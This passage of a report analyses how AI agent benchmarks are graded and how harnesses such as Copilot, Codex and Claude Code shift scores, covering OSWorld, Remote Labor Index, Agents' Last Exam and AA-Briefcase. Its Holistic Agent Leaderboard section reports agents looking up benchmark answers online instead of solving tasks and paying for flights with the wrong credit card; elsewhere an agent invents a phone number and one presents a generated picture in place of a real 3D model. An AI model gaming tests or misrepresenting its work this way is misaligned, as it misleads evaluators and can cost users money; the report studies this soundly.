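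They concluded that 23 of the 150 failures, or 15.3 percent, were wrongly marked as failures. The grader had rejected good work in 16 cases, and in the other 7 the task was impossible. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between 10 and 22 percent.

| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failures reviewed | Good work rejected | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine | 57 | 8 | 2 |
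| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual evidence | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Fields in a business database | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer text against a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 |

In one WebArena task, the agent had to look through the top ten posts about books and list those that recommended a single book. The agent correctly listed all five, but the grading program compared the text of its answer with a stored one and marked it wrong. Such a program can reject a correct list because of different punctuation or an extra sentence. Some tasks are impossible, such as one in OSWorld that asked for a laptop's battery percentage on a simulated machine with no battery.

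If a benchmark reports a success rate of 60 percent and its grader wrongly rejected 10.7 percent of the failures, the corrected rate is about 64 percent. But Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they don't know how many passes were wrong. A review by Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10 percent of the original OSWorld tasks, with some graders too strict and others too lax, which suggests that some passes are wrong.

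These errors matter more as models improve. Suppose 5 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible. Those tasks make up a tenth of the best model's failures when it scores 50 percent, but half when it scores 90 percent. A company studying its model's failures would then spend half its time on impossible tasks.

### Fixed checks, people and models as graders

A fixed check works well when the brief determines the exact result, as with the total in cell C5. It costs little to run and gives the same result every time. WorkArena checks particular database fields, and Dong and colleagues found no mistakes among the 24 failures they reviewed from it. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if 10 percent of the failures it recorded were mistaken, there would be an 8 percent chance of finding none in a sample of 24.

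People can recognise a good solution that the author of a task didn't expect, but they are slow and don't always agree. The two groups of people gave the same verdict on 86 percent of the 104 runs they both reviewed. One group thought the benchmark had been wrong about 20 percent of these runs, and the other thought 13.5 percent. They would probably have agreed more often on ordinary runs, because this set included every run on which the two models disagreed.

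A model can judge thousands of long recordings, which would be too expensive to have people do. To check ClawBench's judge, Zhang and colleagues compared its verdicts with a human reviewer's. The verdicts matched on 93 percent of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85 percent of GPT-5.4's.

The 85 percent agreement on GPT-5.4's runs is much worse than it sounds. The judge passed 10 of the 153 runs, the human reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, which means they passed none of the same runs. A judge that failed every run would have agreed with the human on 140 of the 153, or 92 percent. GPT-5.4's total is about the same with either grader, but the judge's verdicts don't show which tasks GPT-5.4 completed. For Sonnet 4.6, the same arithmetic gives 47 runs that both passed, 4 that only the judge passed and 6 that only the human passed. The judge was also Sonnet 4.6, but these figures show no sign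 that it favoured its own runs.

A model's verdict also depends on how strict its instructions are. On ClawBench's second set of tasks, a program first checks whether the final request went to the right address. DeepSeek V4 Pro then judges whether the request's contents match what the user asked for. Under the lenient rule, a run fails only if something contradicts the user's instruction, while under the strict rule it also fails if anything is ambiguous.

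| Model (all in Hermes) | Final request matched | Passed by lenient judge | Passed by strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 44.6% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 35.4% | 18.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.5% | 34.6% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 33.9% | 12.3% |

Opus 4.7 is scored as completing a quarter of these tasks or more than half, depending on the grader. The four models rank in the same order under both graders, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. The labels also need checking. In May, ClawBench's leaderboard page listed the same figures for a model called Owl Alpha, running in OpenClaw, that NAIL Group had announced for GLM-5.1 in Hermes, so one of the two attributions is presumably a mistake.

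A model judge also needs to see what the agent saw. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its 150 verdicts and the Claude model changed 13. Without the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found only 8 cases of wrongly rejected work, down from 14.

| Grader | Works best when | May pass failed work when | May fail good work when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed check | The brief determines the exact result | The check leaves something out, such as an empty address | The agent finds a valid result that the author didn't expect |
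| Person | The result needs judgement and there are few runs | A small error is buried in a long recording | The instruction is ambiguous and the reviewer reads it too strictly |
| Model | There are many long recordings and several acceptable results | It notices a problem but doesn't count it | It treats the reference run as the only right answer |

ClawBench's judge made both of the errors in the last row. It passed a task on the Make-A-Wish website even though its explanation mentioned that the agent had invented a phone number. In the DoorDash task, it objected that the agent had ordered one box of 20 McNuggets instead of two boxes of 10, but the instruction asked for one box of 20. The judge was probably comparing the agent's order with the human's. It was still right to fail the run, because the agent never placed a valid order.

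Testers can combine the three methods. For the claim with eleven receipts, a fixed check could compare every amount, date and account number with its one correct value. A model could judge whether the agent explained the minibar charge sensibly. A person could then review a sample of the claims, including some that passed, because reviewing only the failures would miss any errors that the earlier checks let through.

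## One model, several products: Copilot and the effect of the harness

On ClawBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 51 tasks with one harness and 87 with another. The harness matters especially for Copilot, because Microsoft builds the harness but takes many of the models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Tables that rank models usually leave Copilot out, and a reader can't assume that Copilot would do as well as the model it runs.

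### The models behind Copilot's office agents

Copilot Cowork brought the technology behind Claude Cowork into Microsoft 365 Copilot, and at first Microsoft offered only Anthropic's models with it. When Copilot Cowork became generally available on 16 June 2026, it ran Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Foley (2026), a journalist who covers Microsoft. Customers in Microsoft's early-access programme could also choose GPT-5.5.

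OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models have since joined them. Microsoft's release log for the product, *(Co)work in Progress* (ilyagrebnov, 2026), last updated on 24 August, calls GPT-5.6 the preferred model for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Users can pick a model and an effort level, or let Auto mode choose. At the June launch, Auto sent slides and other visual work to Anthropic's models and research with citations to OpenAI's. Microsoft also promised Cowork 1, a cheaper model trained specifically for Cowork. Auto would send it everyday tasks, presumably including the claim for eleven receipts.

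In the rest of Microsoft 365 Copilot, OpenAI's models were still the default in June, and Claude was available only in some features. Berry (2026) adds in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude* that Microsoft turned Claude on by default for commercial customers, except in the EU and the UK. An employee in Chicago and a colleague in London could therefore get different models for the same Copilot request, without either having chosen one.

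Published comparisons contain almost nothing on how well these office agents work. Artificial Analysis's comparison of office agents, for example, has no performance scores. Many more results are available for GitHub Copilot, the programming tool, so most of the evidence about Copilot's harness comes from coding.

### GitHub's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

In a 2026 blog post, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, compared its harness with those of the companies whose models it offers. It ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both Claude Code and Copilot CLI, the command-line version of GitHub Copilot. It ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in both Codex CLI and Copilot CLI.

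The test covered five benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 bug fixes from open-source projects, and SWE-bench Pro has larger changes to software. TerminalBench 2 has 89 tasks that the agent carries out by typing commands. SkillsBench measures how well an agent uses "skills", which are packaged instructions for a kind of task. Win-Hill is Microsoft and GitHub's internal benchmark of tasks in Windows. All the agents ran at medium reasoning effort, with the same limit on how much text the model could take in, two hours per task and no human help.

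Four models and five benchmarks gave 20 comparisons. Copilot completed at least as many tasks as the other harness in 14 of them. GitHub attributes the differences in both directions to chance and concludes that the harnesses perform about equally. Copilot also used fewer tokens, the pieces of text that developers charge for, in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The exceptions were the two GPT models on SWE-bench Verified, where Copilot used 7 and 4 percent more.

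GitHub benefits from this conclusion. It sells access to more than 20 models through Copilot, so it needs customers to believe they lose nothing by using Claude or GPT there instead of in the developer's own product. But it claims only that Copilot matches those products on task completion, and it published the comparisons in which Copilot did worse.

The method is weakest on small benchmarks. For those with fewer than 100 tasks, GitHub ran each agent five times and reported the best run. This inflates the scores, as with Google's best of three runs on OSWorld 2.0, but most of the inflation cancels out in the comparison because GitHub did it for every harness. The remaining inflation favours the less consistent harness, since its best run is further above its average.

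Microsoft also runs a benchmark of bug fixes in Business Central, its business-management software. Its *Bug Fixing* leaderboard gives averages for the same Claude models in both products and the share of tasks each agent solved on all five tries.

| Model and harness | Average solved | Solved on all five tries | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 67.9% | 54.5% | 493 seconds |
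| Claude Opus 4.7 in GitHub Copilot | 65.9% | 50.5% | 245 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 65.7% | 45.5% | 219 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in GitHub Copilot | 66.9% | 45.5% | 478 seconds |

This isn't an outside check, but it agrees with GitHub's claim of parity. Claude Code is 2 points ahead with one model and 1.2 points behind with the other, and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap in both cases. Copilot took half as long with Opus 4.7 and twice as long with Opus 4.6, so neither product is simply faster. (The two Opus 4.7 results come from slightly different versions of the benchmark.)

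### How Copilot Fusion took first place

In these tests, one model did all the work on each task. Copilot Fusion, which GitHub launched on 28 October 2026, can use several models on one task. *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a system that routes requests among models and coordinates them within a task. The user selects Fusion from the list of models, as if it were one of them.

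GitHub had tried the approach in an earlier research preview. According to GitHub's *Project HydraFusion*, the software picks one of three ways of working for each request:

- **Single:** one model does the whole task.
- **Cascade:** a cheap model drafts a solution, and an automatic check either accepts it or passes the task to a stronger model.
- **Critique:** one model writes a draft, a model from a different family reviews it without being able to change any files, and the first model revises it once.

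Cascade can save a lot of money if the cheap model usually succeeds and the check catches most of its failures. A check that is too lax lets the cheap model's mistakes through to the user, while one that is too strict makes GitHub pay for both models on most tasks.

HydraFusion beat Claude Opus 5 by 4.9 points on TerminalBench 2.1 at an estimated 67 percent lower cost. It was 1.5 points behind on DeepSWE, a benchmark of changes to large software projects, and 0.1 points behind on a set of tasks from real Copilot sessions. However, GitHub had refined HydraFusion repeatedly on these three benchmarks and reported the best configuration it found. A system tuned this way usually does somewhat worse on new tasks.

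Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models to balance performance* (2026) reports that Fusion at its Max setting scored 71 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, slightly ahead of every rival. It trailed on the other two benchmarks in the firm's Coding Agent Index and finished overall two points behind Claude Code with Opus 5.5. Fusion cost $5.59 per task, compared with $11.42 for Claude Code.

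On 17 November, GitHub (2026) announced that Fusion Max had scored 71.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.1, 5.4 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The benchmark has 66 tasks, so the lead amounts to between three and four tasks. Fusion cost 57 percent less than Opus 5.5 and 88 percent less than Fable 5.2. It led on terminal tasks but not on the other two benchmarks, which may be because GitHub's tuning helped mainly with terminal tasks, or because such tasks suit a mixture of models.

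In early December, Fusion also took first place on the Coding Agent Index. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Fusion登顶AI编程智能体榜，任务成本最高降67%*, lists Fusion Max at 60 points, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in the Antigravity CLI at 59, and Fable 5.2 in Claude Code at 58. The index is the equally weighted average of three benchmarks. One of them, Terminal-Bench 4.1, has only 66 tasks according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, so solving two more would raise an agent's index by one point.

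Fusion took first place without improving its score. Its three October results also average about 60, but Claude Code with Opus 5.5 had about 62 then. The firm has since revised the index, and Opus 5.5 must have dropped to 60 or below.

GitHub's *Copilot Fusion* (2026) advertises first place "at one-third the cost". The comparison is with Claude Code running Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, which wasn't the runner-up and cost $12.61 per task, against $4.13 for Fusion. Artificial Analysis calculates cost from developers' prices per token, including discounts for text that the model has already processed. The figures don't reflect what customers with monthly subscriptions pay, or include the time people spend supervising the agent.

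Fusion's score depends on when GitHub chooses to use each model, so it can't be credited to any single one. The score may change whenever GitHub alters the mix of models.

### GPT-6 Astra in Codex and in ChatGPT Work

OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra in several products, and the cleanest comparison of two of them is in *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), which had agents build 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch. Astra passed 15.8 percent of the tasks in Codex, the best result among more than 20 agents, and 7.9 percent in ChatGPT Work. An earlier version of the benchmark, *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), had already suggested that the harness was the main factor in how well agents did spreadsheet work.

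For each task, the agent received a workbook with instructions, assumptions and questions, and a page of house rules on things like colours and negative numbers. The spreadsheet model in the hardest task would take an experienced person about 33 hours to build. Another task required ten years of daily accounts for a company, a valuation based on them, and answers to 130 questions.

To pass, a workbook had to answer every question correctly and meet most of a list of 129 criteria, of which 105 to 126 applied to any one task. Financial experts had sorted the criteria into four levels of importance, and a workbook could violate at most one criterion at the highest level, two at the second, three at the third and two at the lowest. Fixed checks decided 20 of the criteria, including whether the answers were correct, and GPT-5.6 Sol assessed the rest. On a sample of 12 workbooks, the model's assessments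 matched those of human experts on 96.4 percent of the criteria it assessed.

The two products got about equally many calculations right. They differed in how closely Astra followed the conventions of financial modelling:

- In Codex, Astra set up cells that reject impossible inputs. In ChatGPT Work, it added the same rules but switched off the warnings, so a user could type in a nonsensical interest rate without noticing.
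- In Codex, it built timelines that move when the user changes one date. In ChatGPT Work, it sometimes fixed their length.
- In ChatGPT Work, it often labelled figures as rounded when only their display was.

The formulas in ChatGPT Work's spreadsheets also usually kept working when the inputs changed, whereas Codex tended to produce bloated files, including a small spreadsheet model with about 122,000 formulas.

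Small differences like these can halve a pass rate because the rule has a threshold. An agent may violate at most two of the 41 criteria at the second level of importance. If all 41 apply and an agent violates each one independently 5 percent of the time, it will meet this part of the rule on about 66 percent of tasks. If it violates each one 10 percent of the time, it will do so on only about 21 percent of tasks, although it still meets 90 percent of the criteria on average. Poeltl and colleagues also report a weighted score that gives partial credit, and Codex and ChatGPT Work have similar results on it.

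The gap is also only eight tasks, 16 passes against 8, and each product tried each task once. If the two products were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large between about 1 and 15 percent of the time, depending on how many tasks both passed. The judge is a smaller source of error, since repeated gradings of the same workbook gave different pass-or-fail results in only 1.5 percent of cases. Codex is probably better at these tasks, but 24 passes are too few to show that it is twice as good.

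Running every agent several times would have been expensive, as Poeltl and colleagues spent more than $57,000 on roughly 2,000 attempts, or about $28 each. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the project. An OpenAI model graded the work, but the gap between an OpenAI agent and an Anthropic agent stayed almost the same when Claude Fable 5.1 regraded a sample.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which part of the product made the difference. Codex ran inside an isolated container where it could write and run any code, while the testers operated ChatGPT Work through its website. ChatGPT doesn't show which version of its harness is running. Poeltl and colleagues therefore use "harness" to mean everything a customer receives with the model, including default settings, and their results describe the products as they were on the test dates.

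Anthropic's products differ in a similar way. Claude Fable 5.1 was nearly as accurate in Anthropic's add-in for Excel as in Claude Code or Claude Cowork, but it explained fewer of its formulas and used colours less consistently. Claude Opus 5 also documented its work less in the add-in, so the difference probably comes from the product rather than the model.

Fable 5.1, running in Claude Cowork, was the only agent to answer all 130 questions about the company with ten years of daily accounts. It still failed the task because it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon in its formulas. The workbook would have pleased a customer who needed one valuation, but reusing it every quarter would have required a lot of repairs.

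Microsoft's Copilot is missing here too. The testers opened workbooks in the web version of Excel and ran the add-ins from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

One way to deal with the harness is to use the same one for every model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Earlier work had rarely allowed a fair comparison, because researchers had run four or more of these models with the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

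The paper uses "harness" for the system that hands out the tasks, starts the agents, and records their results and costs. It calls the agent's own prompts, tools and control logic a "scaffold", which is closer to what "harness" means elsewhere. Every agent is tested with the same harness, but the scaffolds can differ. Most of the scaffolds came from earlier research and suited one benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues also wrote a general scaffold and used it on three benchmarks, so they could compare two scaffolds with the same model.

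They cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by running hundreds of virtual machines at once. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each.

The models are now old (the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1), the prices date from September 2025, and some of the findings may be outdated too. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons, whereas on MBABench-2.0, Fable 5.1's average score rose from 86.9 at low effort to 90.1 at maximum. The study's methods for comparing cost and checking the agents' behaviour are still useful.

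#### Accuracy against cost

Kapoor and colleagues plot each agent's accuracy against its cost and mark the "Pareto frontier", the agents that no other agent beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 and the smaller o4-mini both scored 30 percent, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. GPT-5 was therefore off the frontier, and a customer with that kind of work had no reason to pay more for it.

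Often both agents are on the frontier. In June 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page listed GPT-5.5 at 73.2 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 at 70.0 percent, both in the Terminus 2 harness. GPT-5.5 cost $1.82 per task, compared with $0.88 for Opus 4.8. On 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 would solve about three more and cost $94 more, or about $30 for each extra solution. That is cheap if a programmer would otherwise need an hour to do the task. But GPT-5.5 took 38 minutes per task, compared with 8 for Opus 4.8, and some customers would rather have the answer sooner.

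Cost figures from different testers aren't always comparable. Princeton University's *AssistantBench Leaderboard*, part of the same project, calculates costs without the discount for text that a model has already processed. Agents resend most of their text at every step, so leaving out the discount can overstate their costs considerably. It could also change how agents rank on cost, because some reuse more text than others.

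#### Behaviour that scores hide

Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help search the records of runs on four benchmarks. Some agents had looked for the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data, instead of solving the task. Others had paid for flights with the wrong credit card. Agents that looked up the answers could get scores they didn't deserve, and a customer couldn't tell from a low score that an agent's mistakes cost money.

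The records also showed faults in the tests. One scaffold for airline customer service contained leaked data, so Kapoor and colleagues discarded its results as invalid. A web-research benchmark instructed agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right answer but didn't give it because its confidence was low. This lowered its accuracy, though many users would prefer such caution in a product.

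Newer comparisons have adopted some of this. For example, Artificial Analysis's coding index gives zero to attempts that would have passed but broke the rules, and the company publishes how often each agent did so.

### A common harness or the maker's own

A common harness makes it easier to attribute a difference to the model. The developer's own harness is closer to what customers use. The choice can change who wins, as it does on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard:

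| Model | Developer's own harness | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex CLI) | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% |

GPT-5.5 in Codex scores almost the same as Fable 5 in Claude Code, but 2.2 points lower when both models run in a common harness, Terminus 2. The margins of error are about 2 points, so the change in ranking could be chance. Taken at face value, the results show OpenAI's harness adding 5.2 points to its model's score over Terminus 2, and Anthropic's adding 2.7. Someone who tested only in Terminus 2 would therefore conclude that Anthropic has the better model, even though a customer choosing between Codex and Claude Code would see little difference in score.

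A common harness is most useful for comparing the models themselves, for instance when a company wants to build its own agent. It also helps to explain changes over time. OpenAI updated the Codex harness when it launched GPT-6 Astra, so a Codex user who got better results in September couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the new model.

But no harness is neutral, because developers train their models to use particular tools. Poeltl and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in Codex, where it passed no tasks, but they acknowledge that OpenAI probably tuned Codex for its own models. They therefore don't rely on that result alone, and point out that Gemini also passed no tasks in their own harness. The model may not stay fixed either, as Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without telling anyone.

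GitHub's comparison has a related problem. To make the harnesses comparable, GitHub turned off connections to outside tools and a feature that lets an agent search for the tools it needs. Customers can use both features, which may be part of what makes one product better than another. Removing such differences makes the result less informative about the products themselves.

Tests of the whole product are more useful to someone choosing between ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, because they can't buy GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2 as an office assistant. This holds only if the tester records the date, the settings and the cost. Tests in a common harness are mainly useful for working out why one product did better.

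Copilot Cowork lets users switch between Claude and GPT models, so a tester could use it to estimate both how much the choice of model matters and how much Microsoft's harness improves or worsens the results. She would run the month-end reports with each model in Copilot Cowork, and then again in Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work. Microsoft and OpenAI worked together to optimise GPT-5.6 for the Office programs, so a win for GPT in Copilot Cowork wouldn't prove that it is the better model in general, though a Copilot customer could still use the result to choose a model.

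## Paid professional work as a test

Most of the benchmarks so far consist of tasks that someone wrote for the test. The Remote Labor Index consists mainly of projects that freelancers had already done for paying clients, and an agent's score is the percentage it completes at least as well as the freelancer did. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores don't by themselves show that an agent can do a freelancer's job.

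### Where the projects come from

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, built the benchmark described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They advertised on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, and recruited 358 freelancers who had completed 89 jobs there on average. The freelancers sold them samples of their past work for about $41 each. After several rounds of review, 240 projects remained, including about 30 by people the researchers had found elsewhere online.

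The projects include architecture, product design, video, audio, games and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $630. In one project, a client wants a new version of her engagement ring with a differently cut stone. She supplies a photo and a table of measurements, and expects a 3D model and realistic images of the ring in rose and yellow gold.

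The agent receives the client's brief, the input files and a list of file formats the judges can open. It then has to produce the finished files, and it can't ask the client questions or show her a draft.

### How the judges decide

Three people independently compare the agent's files with the professional's and choose one of three ratings:

1. A reasonable client would not accept the agent's work, or it is clearly worse than the professional's.
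2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the professional's work.

The majority decides, and the main result is

automation rate = (number of projects rated 2 or 3) / (number of projects)

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. An overall judgement avoids this problem and takes only 11.4 minutes on average. The judges agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time. But as with ClawBench's judge on GPT-5.4's runs, high agreement was almost guaranteed because nearly all the work was bad. Two judges who each accepted a random 3 percent of projects would also agree about 94 percent of the time. Agreement matters much more now that agents complete many more projects,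 and Mazeika and colleagues expected it to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

In the first round, a general-purpose agent called Manus did best, completing six projects, or 2.5 percent. ChatGPT agent, the only agent mode from the four assistants in that round, completed three. The successes were mostly sound effects, logos, short reports and interactive charts. The failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

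### From 2.5 to 41.3 percent

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Who ran and judged it | Maximum spending per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | The benchmark's creators | $30 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 | Listed on the official leaderboard | Not listed |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Center for AI Safety; Scale AI ran the judging | $150 |
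| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Not stated in Anthropic's table | Not stated in Anthropic's table |

Fable 5's first published success rate, 16.1 percent, covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, 凤凰网 reported. That works out to 35 successes. If the model had failed the other 22 projects, it would still have led easily with 14.6 percent.

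The set-up improved along with the models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026), the July agents ran in Claude Code or Codex CLI on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and had up to 24 hours per project. The Center added a second agent as a critic, which opened the files, compared them with the brief as a demanding client would, and sent the work back until it met the critic's standard or the budget ran out. The Center gives no score for an older model in this set-up, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 4.2 to 15.8 percent came from the models. The choice of model clearly matters, since Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 only 6.3 percent under similar conditions. Both had a limit of $50 per project, a third of Fable 5's, but the Center set the limits so that most projects would finish without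 reaching them.

Even Fable 5's work often had faults that a professional would notice. Its engagement ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. The Center's post shows Fable 5's work on three projects, including the ring, and a client would have rejected all three.

The November figures come from Anthropic, whose table also lists 17.9 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 and Astra are effectively tied, at 51 and 50 projects. Fable 5.2's lead of 48 projects is far too large to be chance. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, Fable 5.2's true rate would probably be between 35 and 47 percent. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at high effort, which wasn't the highest setting.

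These results depend heavily on who judged them. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched people's verdicts on older models, but it accepted far too much work from newer ones. It scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9 percent, compared with 6.3 percent from human judges, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8 percent, compared with 8.3 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was a shapeless mass. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program, which AI judges still do badly.

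Anthropic's scores are probably not inflated in the same way. If an automated judge had more than doubled them, Fable 5.1's real rate would be about 6 to 8 percent, less than half the rate human judges gave the older Fable 5. That would be surprising for a newer and generally better model. This is an inference, though, and a statement identifying the judges would be better evidence.

The success rate more than doubled in the only ten weeks between the releases of Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Much of the index consists of 3D and visual work, and Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 is its best model for designing objects, animations and hardware. The model also improved greatly on other visual tests in the same table. For example, its chart-reading score rose from 44.8 to 73.4 percent. The gain may therefore be real but concentrated in visual work, so there is little reason to expect the success rate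 to double at a company that mainly writes memos.

Gemini's current standing on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is unknown. The newest Gemini model on the July version of the leaderboard is Gemini 3 Pro, with 1.25 percent, or three projects. It was tested before the larger budgets and the critic were introduced, so its score doesn't show what Google's newer models can do. The entry for Gemini 4 Carbon in Anthropic's table is blank. Copilot has no entry.

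### Agents' Last Exam

A benchmark can avoid the expense of human judges if a program can check the answers to its tasks, as in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026). More than 250 industry experts helped to write its more than 1,000 tasks, which cover 55 fields chosen using the US government's classification of occupations. The tasks include calculating legal fees from a billing register, laying out a circuit board and finding out why a payment system is failing. Programs grade the results by comparing them with hidden reference answers, without using a language model.

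This makes the scores cheaper to reproduce than those of the Remote Labor Index, but it limits the exam to work that fixed checks can grade. One project in the Remote Labor Index includes an advertisement meant to make people trust a tree-care company, and a program would have trouble deciding whether it succeeds.

The scores of OpenAI's two flagship models on *Agents' Last Exam* can't be compared directly, because they measure different things on different sets of tasks. OpenAI reported 59.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra at its launch in September, while the later GPT-6.2 Astra has 47.5 percent on version 1.1. OpenAI didn't specify in its table whether the 59.3 percent was a pass rate or a score with partial credit. Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard for the original version lists 59.3 percent as Astra's score with partial credit, and its pass rate as only 34.2 percent. The 47.5 percent is a pass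 rate, consistent with passing 58 of the 122 tasks in the new version.

| | Original version, 147 public tasks | Version 1.1, 122 public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, with partial credit | 59.3% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, pass rate | 34.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, pass rate | Not listed | 47.5% |

On the same version, the pass rate improved by about five points, or six tasks. The change of version raised GPT-6 Astra's pass rate by more than that.

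Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* explains that new versions make some private tasks public and retire some public ones about every six months, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. The page doesn't list which tasks changed. Astra passed about 50 tasks in the original version and 52 in the new one, and its partial credit added up to about 87 full tasks before and 89 after. These totals would fit if version 1.1 had only dropped 25 tasks on which Astra earned almost nothing, but replacing some tasks and repairing others could have the same effect. Either way, most of the rise in Astra's percentage seems to come from the smaller number of tasks.

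The companies' scores are also closer in the new version. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by four points in the original version and now leads by one task, 53 to 52. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 56 tasks, so Google's newest models can compete at professional work.

Some models differ much more in cost than in pass rate. In the original version, GPT-6 Sol passed 32.2 percent of tasks for an estimated $318, while Astra passed 34.2 percent for $1,100. Each passed task therefore cost about $7 with Sol and $22 with Astra. A company with thousands of similar tasks would probably use Sol first, and Astra only for the tasks that Sol fails.

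The benchmark also sorts its tasks into difficulty tiers. At its release in June, agents on average fully passed fewer than 1 percent of the tasks in the hardest tier.

### AA-Briefcase

Most office work involves finding the relevant information first, so Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* gives agents thousands of files from four projects, each lasting several simulated weeks, in fields such as corporate strategy and product management. The agent has to find what it needs in emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and large data exports, and then write a memo or build a spreadsheet or presentation. Many of the 91 tasks are linked to each other.

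The firm grades each result against a rubric, or list of criteria, and compares the models' results in pairs for the quality of their analysis and presentation. It combines the grades and comparisons into an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess in which a larger gap between two ratings means the higher-rated player wins more often.

At first, models were much better at meeting most of a task's criteria than at meeting all of them. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric score at the launch in June 2026, but it met every criterion on only 3 percent of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* (2026). On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model got half of the credit.

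The scores in Anthropic's November table are for version 1.1:

| Model | Rubric score | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 1611 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1569 |

The table doesn't show how many tasks each model finished completely, and as with the partial scores on OSWorld 2.0, readers can't work that out from the rubric score. If each memo had 20 criteria, and meeting one didn't affect the chance of meeting another, a model would have to meet 96.6 percent of them to get half of its memos entirely right. Mistakes tend to cluster in difficult tasks, so a model that meets 66.1 percent of the criteria may still finish some tasks completely, but probably not many.

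In the Remote Labor Index, a judge can overlook a small omission when the work as a whole is as good as the professional's, so the index is less strict than a count of perfect results.

Gemini 4 Carbon and Opus 5.5 meet nearly the same share of criteria, but Opus 5.5's Elo rating is 189 points higher. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about three of every four comparisons between them. The rating gap presumably comes from the analysis and presentation, which probably matter more to someone who has to show slides to a board than to someone who needs the facts in a spreadsheet.

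Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have nearly the same Elo rating, although Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many freelance projects. This supports the idea that Fable 5.2's advantage is largest in visual and technical work. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis runs each task only once per model, so small differences on AA-Briefcase could easily be due to chance.

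### Epoch AI's own work

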